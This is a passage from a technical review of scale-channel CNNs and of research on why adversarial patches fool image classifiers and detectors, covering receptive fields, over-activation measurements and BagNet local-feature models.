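A scale-channel network makes several copies of the image at different sizes and runs the same small CNN, with the same weights, on each copy. Each run is called a scale channel. The network then takes the maximum or average of the class scores over all the channels.

The argument is much like the proof for position. Suppose each copy is larger than the one before by a factor $\gamma$. If the object grows by the same factor, every channel receives what its neighbour received before. The channels then produce the same scores in a different order, so the maximum and the average don't change. This is exactly true only with infinitely many channels. With a finite number, one score drops out at one end of the range and a new one enters at the other, which has little effect if the scores at both ends are low. Jansson and Lindeberg used 17 channels, covering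 sizes from one half to 8.

In Jansson and Lindeberg's networks, each channel processes a resized copy of the image, and all channels take in the same number of pixels. A strongly enlarged copy therefore contributes only the centre of the image, in fine detail, while a small copy contributes a large area at low resolution. They call this arrangement foveated, after the fovea, the small central area of the retina with the sharpest vision.

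The table gives the average accuracy over three ranges of test sizes. Guessing would score about 10%. Above size 4, some digits no longer fit in the image.

| Network and training size | Tested on ½ to 1 | Tested on 1 to 4 | Tested on 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN, size 1 | 88.26% | 50.78% | 11.85% |
| Ordinary CNN, size 2 | 27.87% | 79.88% | 26.08% |
| Ordinary CNN, size 4 | 11.45% | 54.35% | 82.59% |
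| Ordinary CNN, sizes 1 to 4 | 88.23% | 99.09% | 73.98% |
| Scale channels, averaged, size 1 | 99.15% | 99.27% | 90.82% |
| Scale channels, averaged, size 4 | 98.78% | 99.31% | 96.61% |

When trained on digits of a single size and tested on sizes between 1 and 4, the ordinary CNN classified 61.67% correctly, averaged over three training sizes, compared with 99.32% for the scale-channel network. The 61.67% overstates how well the CNN handles new sizes, because the test range includes the size it trained on. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the digits were more than about 1.4 times larger or smaller than in training. When trained on size 4, it did little better than guessing on digits between sizes 0.5 and 1.

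Training on varied sizes made the CNN perform almost as well as the scale-channel network, but only within the range of those sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg also trained the CNN on sizes 1 to 2 and on sizes 2 to 4, and neither helped outside its own range. A network can learn to treat a digit as the same at sizes 1 and 2 without learning anything about size 4.

Looking at several sizes isn't enough on its own. Jansson and Lindeberg also built a version that fed all the channel scores into a layer with learned weights instead of averaging them. After training on a single size, it reached 59.00%, slightly worse than the ordinary CNN, because digits of one size couldn't train suitable weights for the other channels. Another version, in which each channel scanned its whole copy of the image, reached 97.60% and did worst with large digits. Jansson and Lindeberg suspect that it misclassified fragments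 of digits in the enlarged copies because its training hadn't included such fragments.

The digits were close to an ideal case, since each was centred on an empty background. On the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, the scale-channel networks raised accuracy from about 40% to above 70% for images at half size, and from about 30% to about 50% at double size, but they did not make recognition fully independent of size. Shrinking such small images destroys detail, and enlarging them pushes part of the object out of the frame.

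Sosnovik and colleagues build tolerance to changes in size into each layer by rescaling the filters instead of the image. Each filter is a weighted sum of fixed basis patterns, which they calculate in advance at several sizes. The network learns one set of weights and applies it at every size, so when an object changes size, the response moves along an extra size axis in the feature map.

On a set of digits of varying size, the best network with the new architecture had an error of 2.08%, compared with 2.56% for an ordinary CNN. Adding rescaled training images lowered the errors to 1.76% and 1.96% respectively. Augmentation alone therefore improved on the ordinary CNN slightly more than the new architecture alone did, and combining the two worked best.

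Such designs have done less well on harder images. Altstidl and colleagues compared an ordinary CNN with eight designs that handle size in some way, including two of their own. They used emojis, digits, traffic signs and objects in aerial photographs, with objects between 17 and 64 pixels wide. In the most informative test, they trained the networks on the middle third of these sizes and tested them on the smaller and larger objects. No design was the most accurate on all four datasets, and none kept its accuracy when the sizes differed greatly from those in training. Small objects were harder to classify than large ones.

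A simple ensemble, which runs the same CNN on three sizes of the image and averages the features, was among the most stable designs. It often did better than networks with scale-equivariant filters like those of Sosnovik and colleagues. The two new designs were also quite stable, but they took roughly 60 to 80 times as long as the ordinary CNN for each pass through the training images. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that equivariance to scale may matter less than researchers had assumed, or that the networks have less of it than they should in theory.

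An ordinary CNN is "scale-invariant" only in the sense that it has learned from its training images to recognize patterns over a range of sizes, which ends not far beyond the sizes in those images. Special architectures extend this range, but so far they have come close to full invariance only on simple images.

### Why a patch still works in so many places

A one-pixel shift can change the network's answer for an ordinary photograph, while an adversarial patch keeps working almost anywhere, probably because the attacker optimised it to do so. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch over random positions, sizes and rotations, so a pattern that worked only at some offsets from the grid would have scored badly. No one selects ordinary photographs this way. If this explanation is right, the patch's robustness comes mostly from its optimisation and is weak evidence of how well the network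 recognises patterns in general.

This is an inference, and testing it would require comparing patches that differ only in the range of positions and sizes used to optimise them. The closest evidence comes from *LaVAN*, where a patch made for one image and one position failed when shifted by a single pixel, while the universal patches were far less sensitive to position. But Karmon and colleagues had also optimised the universal patches over many images, so varied positions may not fully explain the difference. The contrast is also smaller than it first appears, because a patch that succeeds 90% of the time still fails one time in ten, and most photographs keep their label after a one-pixel shift.

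### Where the patch's own tolerance ends

Position still matters for a universal patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) presents *PatchMap*, a collection of results from pasting ten ready-made patches into ImageNet photographs on a fine grid of positions and recording ResNet-50's answers. The patches were 50, 25 or 10 pixels wide. The paper calls the benchmark exhaustive, but the first release has about 100 million results, less than 1% of all the combinations of image, patch, size and position.

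At least one position of a patch 50 pixels wide changed ResNet-50's answer for 84% to 94% of the images it had classified correctly. With a patch 10 pixels wide, or 0.2% of the image, the share was about 70%. The search behind these rates tried thousands of positions per image and counted any wrong label as a success. Given how often a one-pixel shift changes the answer, it isn't surprising that a small disturbance somewhere in the image does too.

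Kimhi and colleagues then tried to choose a good position without access to the network under attack. They used a second network to mark which pixels belong to an object. They then put the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. A 50-pixel patch placed this way changed ResNet-50's answer on 46% of images, compared with 39% at a random position and 32% at the best of four fixed positions.

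They report a gain of 8 percentage points over random placement and 13 over fixed placement. In their comparison of 50- and 25-pixel patches across several networks, however, the gain over random placement is at most 7 points. They report a 9-point gain for a 10-pixel patch on the smaller network ResNet-18, where the share of changed answers rose from 18% to 27%. Part of the gain must come from hiding the object, since the method picks the spot where the patch hides most of it, and the results don't separate this from the effect of the pattern.

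Shrinking the same patch from 50 to 25 pixels cut its success rate on ResNet-50 at random positions from 39% to 19%. The smaller patch had a quarter of the area and finer details, and either change could have weakened it. Niederhut's shirt is clearer evidence that rescaling matters, because he shrank the whole scene, so the pattern kept its share of the image.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, offer an explanation for why the attacker's signal fades when the patch appears smaller. Whether software has resized the patch or the camera is further away, each pixel in the new image averages several neighbouring colours. This blurs the fine patterns that carry the signal.

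A physical test of person detectors used a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures to show every patch at exactly the same place and angle. As the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away, the patches tended to become less effective, even though the optimisation had included random changes of size. The decline was uneven, with large spikes at some distances. The detector's confidence in the figures without any patch also fell, so there was less confidence for a patch to suppress.

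Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches survive rescaling by grouping neighbouring pixels into small areas of a single colour and adjusting these areas throughout the optimisation. They measured the result by average precision, a detection score that was 100% without a patch. In digital tests on YOLOv2, an older patch without such areas lowered it to 24.97%, and the best new patch lowered it to 16.28%. Grouping the pixels only after the optimisation gave 30.64%, so coarsening a finished patch didn't help. The new patches also worked better than the old one at most distances in front of the camera. Both results fit the idea that colour mixing weakens a patch, but the researchers didn't measure the mixing separately from other effects of distance, such as changes in lighting and losses in the camera.

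## How can one small region outweigh the rest of the image?

The logit of a class in ResNet-50 is the mean of 49 local logits, and a few extreme values can pull a mean a long way. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph the true class scores 2 at every position, and the attacker's target class scores 0. A patch then takes control of $k$ positions, where the true class falls to 0 and the target class rises to $x$. The target class wins if its total is larger:

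$$kx > 2(49-k)$$

| Positions the patch controls ($k$) | Total left for the true class | Target score needed at each controlled position ($x$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | more than 96 |
| 9 | 80 | more than 8.9 |
| 16 | 66 | more than 4.1 |
| 25 | 48 | more than 1.92 |

A patch that controls one position needs a score 48 times as high as the true class had there. With 25 positions, a score slightly below 2 at each is enough. A patch can therefore make up for limited reach (the number of positions it controls) with greater strength (its score at each of them), and vice versa.

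Nothing in the network limits the strength, since ReLU does not cap positive features. If each position instead counted as one vote for its highest-scoring class, any $x$ above 0 would have the same effect, and the patch would need 25 of the 49 positions to win.

The example is simpler than a real attack in two ways. First, local logits can be negative, so a patch can also push the true class below 0. A patch with a single position could succeed by raising the target to 50 and lowering the true class to −47. According to Xiang and colleagues, negative local scores contribute little to correct answers on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them this way. Second, attackers usually want more than a narrow margin. To raise the target's final logit 3 above the true class's, which gives about 95% confidence if there are only two classes, a patch with nine positions needs a score of about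 25 at each position instead of 8.9.

### How far the effect reaches

Xiang and colleagues studied the local predictions of ResNet-50, meaning the class with the highest local logit at each position. They attacked 5,000 random ImageNet validation images with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, about 39×39 on a 224×224 image. They did the same with all the validation images of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

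| Dataset | Wrong local predictions, no patch | Wrong local predictions, with patch | Wrong final answers, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch raised the share of wrong local predictions by 24.5 percentage points, or about 12 of the 49 positions. This probably understates how many positions the patch affected, because most were already wrong without it, and switching from another wrong class to the target class didn't change the count. ImageNette gives a better estimate because few positions were wrong to begin with. There the increase was 41.1 points, or about 20 positions.

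On clean ImageNet images, 59.9% of local predictions were wrong, yet the whole network classifies about 76% of such images correctly. This is possible because wrong predictions can be spread over hundreds of classes, and positions on the object may have much higher scores than positions on the background. So a minority of positions can decide the answer even in an ordinary photograph, and a patch exploits this.

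The patch's reach alone is unlikely to explain the wrong final answers. On ImageNette, almost 44% of local predictions were still correct under attack, yet the final answer was wrong 99.1% of the time. The positions that favoured the wrong class must usually have had higher scores. Xiang and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the local logits above 20 on attacked ImageNet images, where the patches tended to create extremely large scores for the attacker's class.

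They blame the network's wide theoretical receptive field, which lets a small patch affect most positions, and its use of averaging, which doesn't limit large values. They add that a narrow field wouldn't be enough on its own, because an attacker could still create larger values at the fewer positions the patch affects.

The evidence for the first cause is weaker because the case study used only ResNet-50 and so never varied the width of the field. It shows that a patch's effect extends to many positions, but not how much less vulnerable the same network would be with a narrower field.

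### Why a concentrated effect has to be strong

Yu and colleagues start from the fact that the effective receptive field is much smaller than the theoretical one. They argue that a patch can strongly affect only the positions near it, so the change there has to be large. They measure this change by the norm (length) of a feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

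Let $f_{ij}$ be the feature vector at one position in the clean image, and let $d_{ij}$ be the change that the patch causes, so that the patched image has the vector $f_{ij}+d_{ij}$. The first step is to work out where the change occurs. Imagine the clean image $I$ fading gradually into the patched image $I'$. At every moment, the gradient tells us how strongly a feature reacts to a slight change in each pixel. Adding up these reactions gives the whole change:

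$$d_{ijm} = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\nabla f_{ijm}(I+\gamma(I'-I))\big]\cdot(I'-I)$$

Here $m$ is one entry of the feature vector, and $\gamma$ runs evenly from 0 to 1. Pixels outside the patch don't change, so they add nothing. Yu and colleagues then replace the average gradient with the effective receptive field. The change is therefore largest at the patch and falls off around it in a roughly Gaussian curve.

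The second step is to write down what the attacker needs. The target class $t$ must get a higher total than the true class $y$. Yu and colleagues ignore the biases, and also the target's score in the clean image, which they take to be close to zero compared with the score of the true class. This leaves

$$\sum_{i,j}(w_t-w_y)\cdot d_{ij} \;>\; \sum_{i,j} w_y\cdot f_{ij}$$

The left side is how much the patch raises the target's score relative to the true class's score. The right side is the evidence for the true class in the clean image.

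In the third step, they turn these products into lengths. The product of two vectors equals the product of their norms times the cosine of the angle between them. Yu and colleagues assume that every clean vector points exactly along $w_y$, so its cosine is 1. They also assume that $w_t$ and $w_y$ are perpendicular and that $w_t$ is no longer than $w_y$. If the two are equally long, the best direction for the change is halfway between $w_t$ and the opposite of $w_y$. It is then at 45 degrees to both, and the two cosines add up to $\sqrt2$. The condition becomes

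$$\sqrt2\,\sum_{i,j}\|d_{ij}\| \;>\; \sum_{i,j}\|f_{ij}\|$$

The average change over all 49 positions must therefore have a norm of at least 0.71 times the mean clean norm. A patch that changed every position equally would need a change of only that size at each one, while a patch that changed a single position would need a change there of about 35 times the mean clean norm.

The last step applies this to a real patch, whose effect lies between these extremes. Yu and colleagues define $R$ as the largest change divided by the mean clean norm. The condition above then gives

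$$R = \frac{\max\|d_{ij}\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|f_{ij}\|} \;>\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\max\|d_{ij}\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|d_{ij}\|}$$

The fraction on the right depends only on how concentrated the change is, which follows from the patch size and the effective receptive field. For a patch covering 5% of the image and the measured field radius of 71, the result is 2.2.

By the same formula, such a change is as concentrated as one spread evenly over about 16 of the 49 positions. In the example at the start of this section, a patch that controlled 16 positions needed a target score of 4.1, about twice the true class's score of 2. The two calculations measure different things, but they suggest roughly similar strengths.

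### What the measurements show

Yu and colleagues tested the estimate on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They made universal patches with the method from *LaVAN* and put them at random positions, which reduced the network's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.3%. The largest norm in the last grid was clearly higher in patched images than in clean ones, and the change decreased with distance from the patch in a roughly Gaussian curve, as predicted. $R$ was above 2.2 in 99.2% of the images.

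They also measured $R$ at the end of each of the network's four stages. For these measurements, they used the average change at the centre of the patch instead of the maximum, because the earlier feature maps are less smooth.

| Measured at the end of | Grid | Average $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 56×56 | 1.05 |
| Second stage | 28×28 | 1.80 |
| Third stage | 14×14 | 2.98 |
| Fourth stage | 7×7 | 3.39 |

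After the first stage, the change is about as large as an ordinary feature vector. Replacing part of a photograph with any other object could easily have an effect of this size. By the end of the network, the change is more than three times as large as an ordinary vector, so most of the patch's advantage develops in the deeper layers.

### How far to trust the estimate

The value 2.2 is an estimate, not a strict lower bound, because one idealised assumption raises it and another lowers it. Clean feature vectors don't point exactly along the weights of the true class, so a real patch has less evidence to overcome than assumed. But the changes the patch causes don't point exactly in the ideal direction either, so they must be larger than assumed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a real network generally reaches neither limit, and they rely on the estimate's close match with the experiment.

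The match is good evidence that a successful patch produces a large change, but weaker evidence for each step of the derivation, because most images could exceed a bound of 2.2 even if some of the assumptions behind the bound were wrong.

The estimate assumes that the change points in the ideal direction, which is partly away from the true class. This fits universal patches especially badly, because the true class differs from image to image and one patch can't point away from all of them. If the change points only towards the target class, the factor $\sqrt2$ drops out and the estimate rises from 2.2 to about 3.1. This is close to the average of 3.39 in the last grid, although the imperfect alignment of the clean vectors would lower the estimate again.

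Perpendicular weights are a reasonable assumption for very different classes, such as "toaster" and a breed of dog. Yu and colleagues say the assumption holds approximately in common CNNs. It is less convincing for two similar breeds, whose weights probably have a lot in common. The target breed would then already have a considerable score before the attack, so the patch would have a smaller gap to close.

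The argument also depends on the patch being universal, because the patch has to change the features in nearly the same way in every image. A patch made for one photograph could be tailored to remove evidence for that photograph's class and add evidence for another, so it might succeed with smaller feature vectors. Yu and colleagues tested this indirectly with a network that shortens unusually long feature vectors, a defence covered later. The network classified 58.3% of images correctly when attacked with a universal patch, and 50.6% when each patch was made for one image but still had to work at any position. The single-image patches were somewhat more effective, but the network kept most of its accuracy, and Yu and colleagues couldn't explain why.

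They also varied the patch's shape. A long, narrow patch spreads its effect over more positions, so it should need less strength and be weakened less when the network shortens long vectors. With the area unchanged, accuracy was 58.1% when the patch was twice as wide as it was high and 55.4% when it was four times as wide. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

A patch also needs less strength when the object's own features are weak. In one photograph of chocolate sauce, the patch still decided the prediction after the network had shortened the long vectors. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce had too little texture to produce large features. In the example at the start, the patch would need only half the strength if the true class scored 1 instead of 2 at every position.

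### Is the receptive field too large or too small?

Xiang and colleagues emphasise that the theoretical receptive field is large, while Yu and colleagues emphasise that the effective one is small. These explanations are compatible, because the first is mainly about which pixels can influence a unit and the second is mainly about how strongly they do.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If reach is the main problem, a network with narrower receptive fields should be easier to protect, because fewer positions can depend on the patch. If Yu and colleagues are right, a successful patch in an ordinary CNN should produce a peak of very large features around its own position, and that peak should be lower in a network with a wider effective field. A lower peak wouldn't make such a network safe, because a patch that affects more positions can change the output with smaller features.

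Both papers find unusually large values in patched images and identify averaging as the step that lets these values decide the answer. Xiang and colleagues also say in a footnote that each feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, so a patch far from that centre has little influence on it. Yu and colleagues base their argument on the same premise.

The effective field is the better guide to what a typical patch does. The theoretical field would allow a patch to affect all 49 positions equally. Yu's measurements imply a change about as concentrated as one spread over 16 positions, and Xiang's ImageNette results imply that about 20 local predictions became wrong. These figures come from different patches and measures, so their closeness may be partly luck, but both are far below 49. The theoretical field matters more for proving that a defence works, because a proof must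 cover every possible patch, including one with unusual influence far from its position.

A stronger patch can also affect a larger area. Under the idealised assumptions above, a patch can change the local prediction wherever the change it causes exceeds 0.71 times the clean norm. If that change peaks at 3.39 times the clean norm and falls off like a Gaussian curve, the patch can change predictions out to about 1.8 standard deviations away, where its effect is about a fifth of its maximum. Doubling the peak would extend the limit to about 2.1 standard deviations and enlarge the affected area by about 44%. A patch with a strong, concentrated effect can therefore cause wrong local predictions across much of the grid, so both sets of measurements can be right.

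A more direct test varies the width of the receptive field while keeping the rest of the network as similar as possible. Xiang and colleagues did this by analysing ResNet-50 alongside three BagNets, which have a similar structure but replace some of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. The BagNets' theoretical receptive fields are 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide, compared with 483 for ResNet-50. They also use such networks in a defence covered later.

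### The same pattern in networks without a final average

Large activations also occur beyond the attacks and networks that Yu and colleagues chose. *LanCe* (2019) had already reported that adversarial patches cause abnormal activations that overwhelm those of other patterns in the image. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (2022), Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues studied this effect, called over-activation, in networks for other tasks.

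Some of their networks perform semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. These networks don't end with an average over all positions, so a patch can't change the labels of distant pixels by dominating a final average. It has to affect the features at those pixels, though it may do so partly through pooling steps inside the network that give every pixel some information about the whole image.

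Rossolini and colleagues attacked three such networks with patches in street scenes of 2048×1024 pixels. They measured accuracy on the pixels outside the patch by mean intersection over union. This is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the area the two cover together, then averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

| Network | No patch | Random patch, 8.6% of image | Adversarial patch, 2.1% | Adversarial patch, 3.8% | Adversarial patch, 8.6% |
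|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.702 | 0.663 | 0.532 |
| BiSeNet | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.475 | 0.323 | 0.220 |
| ICNet | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.549 | 0.430 |

The random patches did little harm, so the damage from the adversarial patches comes from their pattern, not just their size. The smallest adversarial patch harmed BiSeNet more than the largest random patch harmed any of the three networks, and the largest adversarial patch cut BiSeNet's score by about two thirds. The damage also differed greatly between networks.

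Rossolini and colleagues measured over-activation by calculating how many standard deviations each activation lay from its average on clean images. In the early layers, they found medium to high over-activation where the patch was, and it became stronger in deeper layers, much as $R$ did in ResNet-50. Ordinary parts of an image also caused over-activation in the early layers, but it didn't persist in the deeper ones. A strong early response is therefore poor evidence of a patch unless it persists through the network.

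### Can a patch work without large activations?

If a patch needs large activations to work, keeping them small should make it less harmful. Rossolini and colleagues tested this by optimising patches both to cause errors and to avoid over-activation. A number β between 0 and 1 set the balance. At β = 1 the patch was an ordinary attack, and lower values put more weight on keeping activations small.

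*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Rossolini, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the academic year 2022/23, reports a similar test on ICNet. At low values of β, the activations stayed close to their usual range, and the patches did about as little harm as random ones. At higher values, errors and over-activation both increased. At β = 0.8, the activations alone were enough to separate all the patched images from the clean ones.

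This is stronger evidence than comparing ordinary patches with clean images, because the experiment deliberately changed the activations and the harm changed with them. But it doesn't rule out a harmful patch with small activations, because another optimisation method might find one where this method didn't. The thesis and the earlier paper also come from the same research group, so neither independently confirms the other.

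Rossolini also gives a shorter version of Yu's derivation for a single output pixel. Let $h$ be the clean feature vector at that pixel and $\hat h$ the change. If the change points towards the target class, the attack succeeds with high confidence only if

$$\|\hat h\| \gg \alpha\,\|h\|$$

where α is close to 1 when the network was confident in the right class. The derivation involves no final average, so the strength isn't needed to outweigh other positions. The change only has to outweigh what was already at that pixel, but it has to do so from a distance, where the patch has less influence. Rossolini concludes that a patch must produce even larger activations near its own position to make up for this loss.

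The derivation is less conclusive than it looks. The "much greater than" sign comes from requiring high confidence, and a narrow win would need only a change about as large as the clean vector. A large change also doesn't always produce a large new vector. If the patch replaced all the evidence for the true class with the same amount of evidence for the target class, the norm would stay the same. As in Yu's argument, the patch's universality rules this out, because a universal patch can't be tailored to the class it has to remove.

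Over-activation also appears with printed patches. Rossolini and colleagues compared photographs from APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of scenes with a printed patch, with 1,000 ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset. They scored each image by its over-activation in several layers of an object detector. A randomly chosen patched photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 98.6% of the time for Faster R-CNN and 98.7% for RetinaNet. Other differences between the two collections may have contributed to this result.

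Such scores are less reliable when an attacker uses several patches. *SpaNN* (2025) criticises earlier methods of detecting patches, including those based on unusually high activations, because many of them assume a single patch and all depend on fixed thresholds. The example at the start of this section shows why the number of patches could matter, since two patches in different places can control more positions than one, and so each can be weaker. Large activations are also not always a sign of an attack, because vision transformers can produce image tokens with very large norms for ordinary photographs.

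### How the effect spreads from the patch

Remote patches, which lie completely outside the object they are meant to hide, also show how influence falls off with distance. *Optimal Remote Adversarial Patches are NOT Rectangles* (Oonishi and Nakai, 2022) presents a theoretical analysis in which a patch's effect spreads in nearly concentric circles. This suggests that a patch of a given area should be curved around its target, because a rectangle's corners lie further away and contribute less. In the paper's tests, the average detection rate was 12.81% with a rectangular patch and 9.27% with an arc-shaped one.

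The same researchers returned to the subject with Oonishi and Nakai (2025), in *Universal Shape of Strong Remote Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They found nearly concentric spreading in CNNs built mainly from 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1, the case that Luo and colleagues' theory of the effective field describes best. The most effective patch shape depended on the network's structure, and in scenes imitating autonomous driving it was a crescent. These results support the idea that distance limits a patch's influence, but they don't measure the size of the features inside the network.

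How far a remote patch's effect reaches also depends on the object. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) points out that face detectors often have to find small, distant faces, and that only a small area of the image affects the detection of each one. A patch beside one face may therefore have little effect on a face further away.

### Where the large values come from

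A patch can create such large features even though pixel values have an upper limit. A likely reason is that ordinary objects rarely match a network's filters exactly. For example, the 3×3 filter for a diagonal line gives a sum of 3 only for a perfect line of 1s on a background of 0s. If the line has a brightness of 0.7 on a background of 0.3, which is more like a real photograph, the sum is only 0.3, a tenth as large.

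An attacker can adjust every pixel in the patch to get a strong response from many filters at once, and can choose combinations that later layers also respond to strongly. Small advantages in each layer could then add up to a large one by the final layer. This would explain why $R$ grows with depth, and why the over-activation from ordinary parts of an image fades. A bright edge, for example, may match one early filter very well without forming the combination that later filters respond to. *LanCe* similarly describes patches as patterns that usually sacrifice meaningful structure to produce abnormal activations.

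Yu and colleagues partly explain how the peak develops by asking what the input of a convolution must look like if its output has a sharp peak. Working backwards through a layer with random weights, they find that the influence of each output value fades within about one filter width. A peak in the last grid therefore usually comes from a peak at the same place in the layer before, and so on back towards the patch. Their calculation, which is simplified to one dimension and one channel, explains why the peak stays near the patch, but not why it grows by a particular amount from one layer to the next.

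Rossolini and colleagues also leave this question open. They say the link between patches and over-activation is evident, but that it is less clear why some layers are affected more than others.

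## Why do networks learn to rely on local patterns, and can training change it?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its error on the training images. If small details are enough to tell the classes apart, the network can reach a low error without learning how the parts of an object fit together. On ImageNet, small details are enough for most images.

### What tiles alone can achieve

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, showed this with BagNets, which use only small details. A BagNet classifies each small square of the image, called a tile, separately and averages the scores. The tiles are as wide as the network's receptive field, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels depending on the version.

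A BagNet only averages the scores, so a tile's position in the image makes no difference. The name comes from an older method, the bag of features, which classifies an image by how often certain local features occur in it, much as one might guess the topic of a text from its word counts. The best of these older models had the right class among their top five predictions (top-5 accuracy) for up to 75% of ImageNet images. BagNets reached 80.5% with 17-pixel tiles, about the level of AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel tiles. A 17-pixel tile covers only 0.6% of a 224×224 image, and a 33-pixel tile covers about 2%, the same share as the patches in *LaVAN*.

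The tiles with the highest scores show how this is possible. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs are typically holding up the fish. For "book jacket", the evidence came mainly from text on the cover, so T-shirts and websites with text also scored highly. A BagNet cannot check such evidence against the rest of the picture. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels, with no frame or saddle, would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

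They also tested how much the size of the local scores matters by replacing each score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if below. With a suitable threshold, the top-5 accuracy of the BagNet with 33-pixel tiles stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original. So this network hardly needs very high local scores to classify ordinary photographs, although such scores let a small patch outweigh the rest of an image.

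### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

BagNets show that local features are enough for much of ImageNet, but an ordinary CNN could still solve the task differently. Brendel and Bethge first checked this with scrambled images, generated by an algorithm to have nearly the same local features as the originals in a different arrangement. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, which people find much harder to recognise.

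The scrambling algorithm matches the activations inside a CNN, so it preserves the kind of feature such a network uses. This makes the test rather favourable to VGG-16. The algorithm also doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons researchers had not fully worked out, so the result may not apply to those networks.

Another experiment measured whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution to the score. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of a class for image $x$, and let $\delta_i$ be the change from covering tile $i$. In a BagNet,

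$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

as long as the covered tiles are further apart than the width of a tile. If covering a wheel lowers the score for "bike" by 2 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1, covering both lowers it by exactly 3. A network that relates the wheel to the saddle could give a different total.

Brendel and Bethge covered parts of each image with evenly spaced squares of average colour, first one at a time and then all together, which hid about a quarter of the image. They then measured how well the sum of the separate squares' effects on the network's output correlated with the effect of all the squares together. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. A high correlation only means that the two quantities rise and fall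 together, not that they are equal, so even VGG-16 may not add up its evidence as strictly as a BagNet does.

They also used BagNets to find which parts of an image matter to other networks. Covering the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels to which the BagNet with 17-pixel tiles gave the most weight, about 13% of the image, cut the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. Covering squares chosen by four standard methods for finding important pixels lowered it less in every case, even though those methods had full access to the network under test. The ordinary networks therefore depended on many of the same details as the BagNet, but losing them affected the deeper networks less.

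If local details carry this much weight, even an unaltered piece of a photograph should sometimes act as a weak patch. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues tested this in *Patch Shortcuts* on a ResNet-50 trained to decide whether a street scene contained a car. They used a BagNet to find 17×17-pixel pieces, each about 1.8% of the image, that it strongly classified as "car" but that showed something else, such as a trash can or a curb. They then copied each piece to 198 positions in the image it came from, one position at a time.

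The ResNet-50's rate of false "car" answers rose from 10% to 20%. On average, a piece chosen with the BagNet caused a false answer at about 21 of the 198 positions, compared with 12 for a random piece without a car. Shuffling the pixels of the chosen pieces or replacing them with their average colour reduced the 21 to between 5 and 8. The edges of the pasted square therefore caused some errors, but the content caused most of them. The pieces caused the most false answers in the lower part of the image, where cars usually are, so the network had also learned something about position.

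This effect is much weaker than that of an optimised patch, and the attacker's task was easy because there were only two classes. Casper and colleagues found almost no effect when they pasted whole natural images into photographs to make the network choose one particular class out of 1,000. Ordinary local details can mislead a network, but optimisation gives adversarial patches most of their strength.

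### Texture or shape?

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape.

In 2020, Katherine Hermann and colleagues disputed the cause of this difference, tracing much of it to the way developers prepare training images. Random crops often cut away part of an object's outline, which makes its shape a less reliable cue. CNNs trained with milder crops and added blur, noise and colour distortion chose shape over texture in most of the conflicting images.

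In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned this test because forcing a network to choose between two cues shows which one it favors, but not how much it depends on each. When they suppressed one cue at a time, they found that CNNs depended mainly on local shape, and less on texture than the earlier result suggested. This fits the BagNet results, since a beak or the edge of a slice of cucumber is a local detail but not a texture.

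Burgert and colleagues also found that newer architectures and training methods reduce the dependence on local shape. On the original test, very large vision transformers come much closer than the CNNs of 2018 to people's preference for shape. The claim that vision networks rely on texture therefore describes that generation of networks better than current ones.

### Does one label per image make a patch so powerful?

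An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one label. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier must therefore learn to detect the most "salient" item, and that a patch determines the label because it is much more salient than any real object. So they expected a toaster patch to do much less harm to an object detector, which doesn't have to choose one item.

The prediction held for Faster R-CNN and a patch like Brown's, but that patch wasn't designed to hide anything. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, show how much the result depends on the attacker's goal. They attacked YOLOv3, a detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and classes for each cell.

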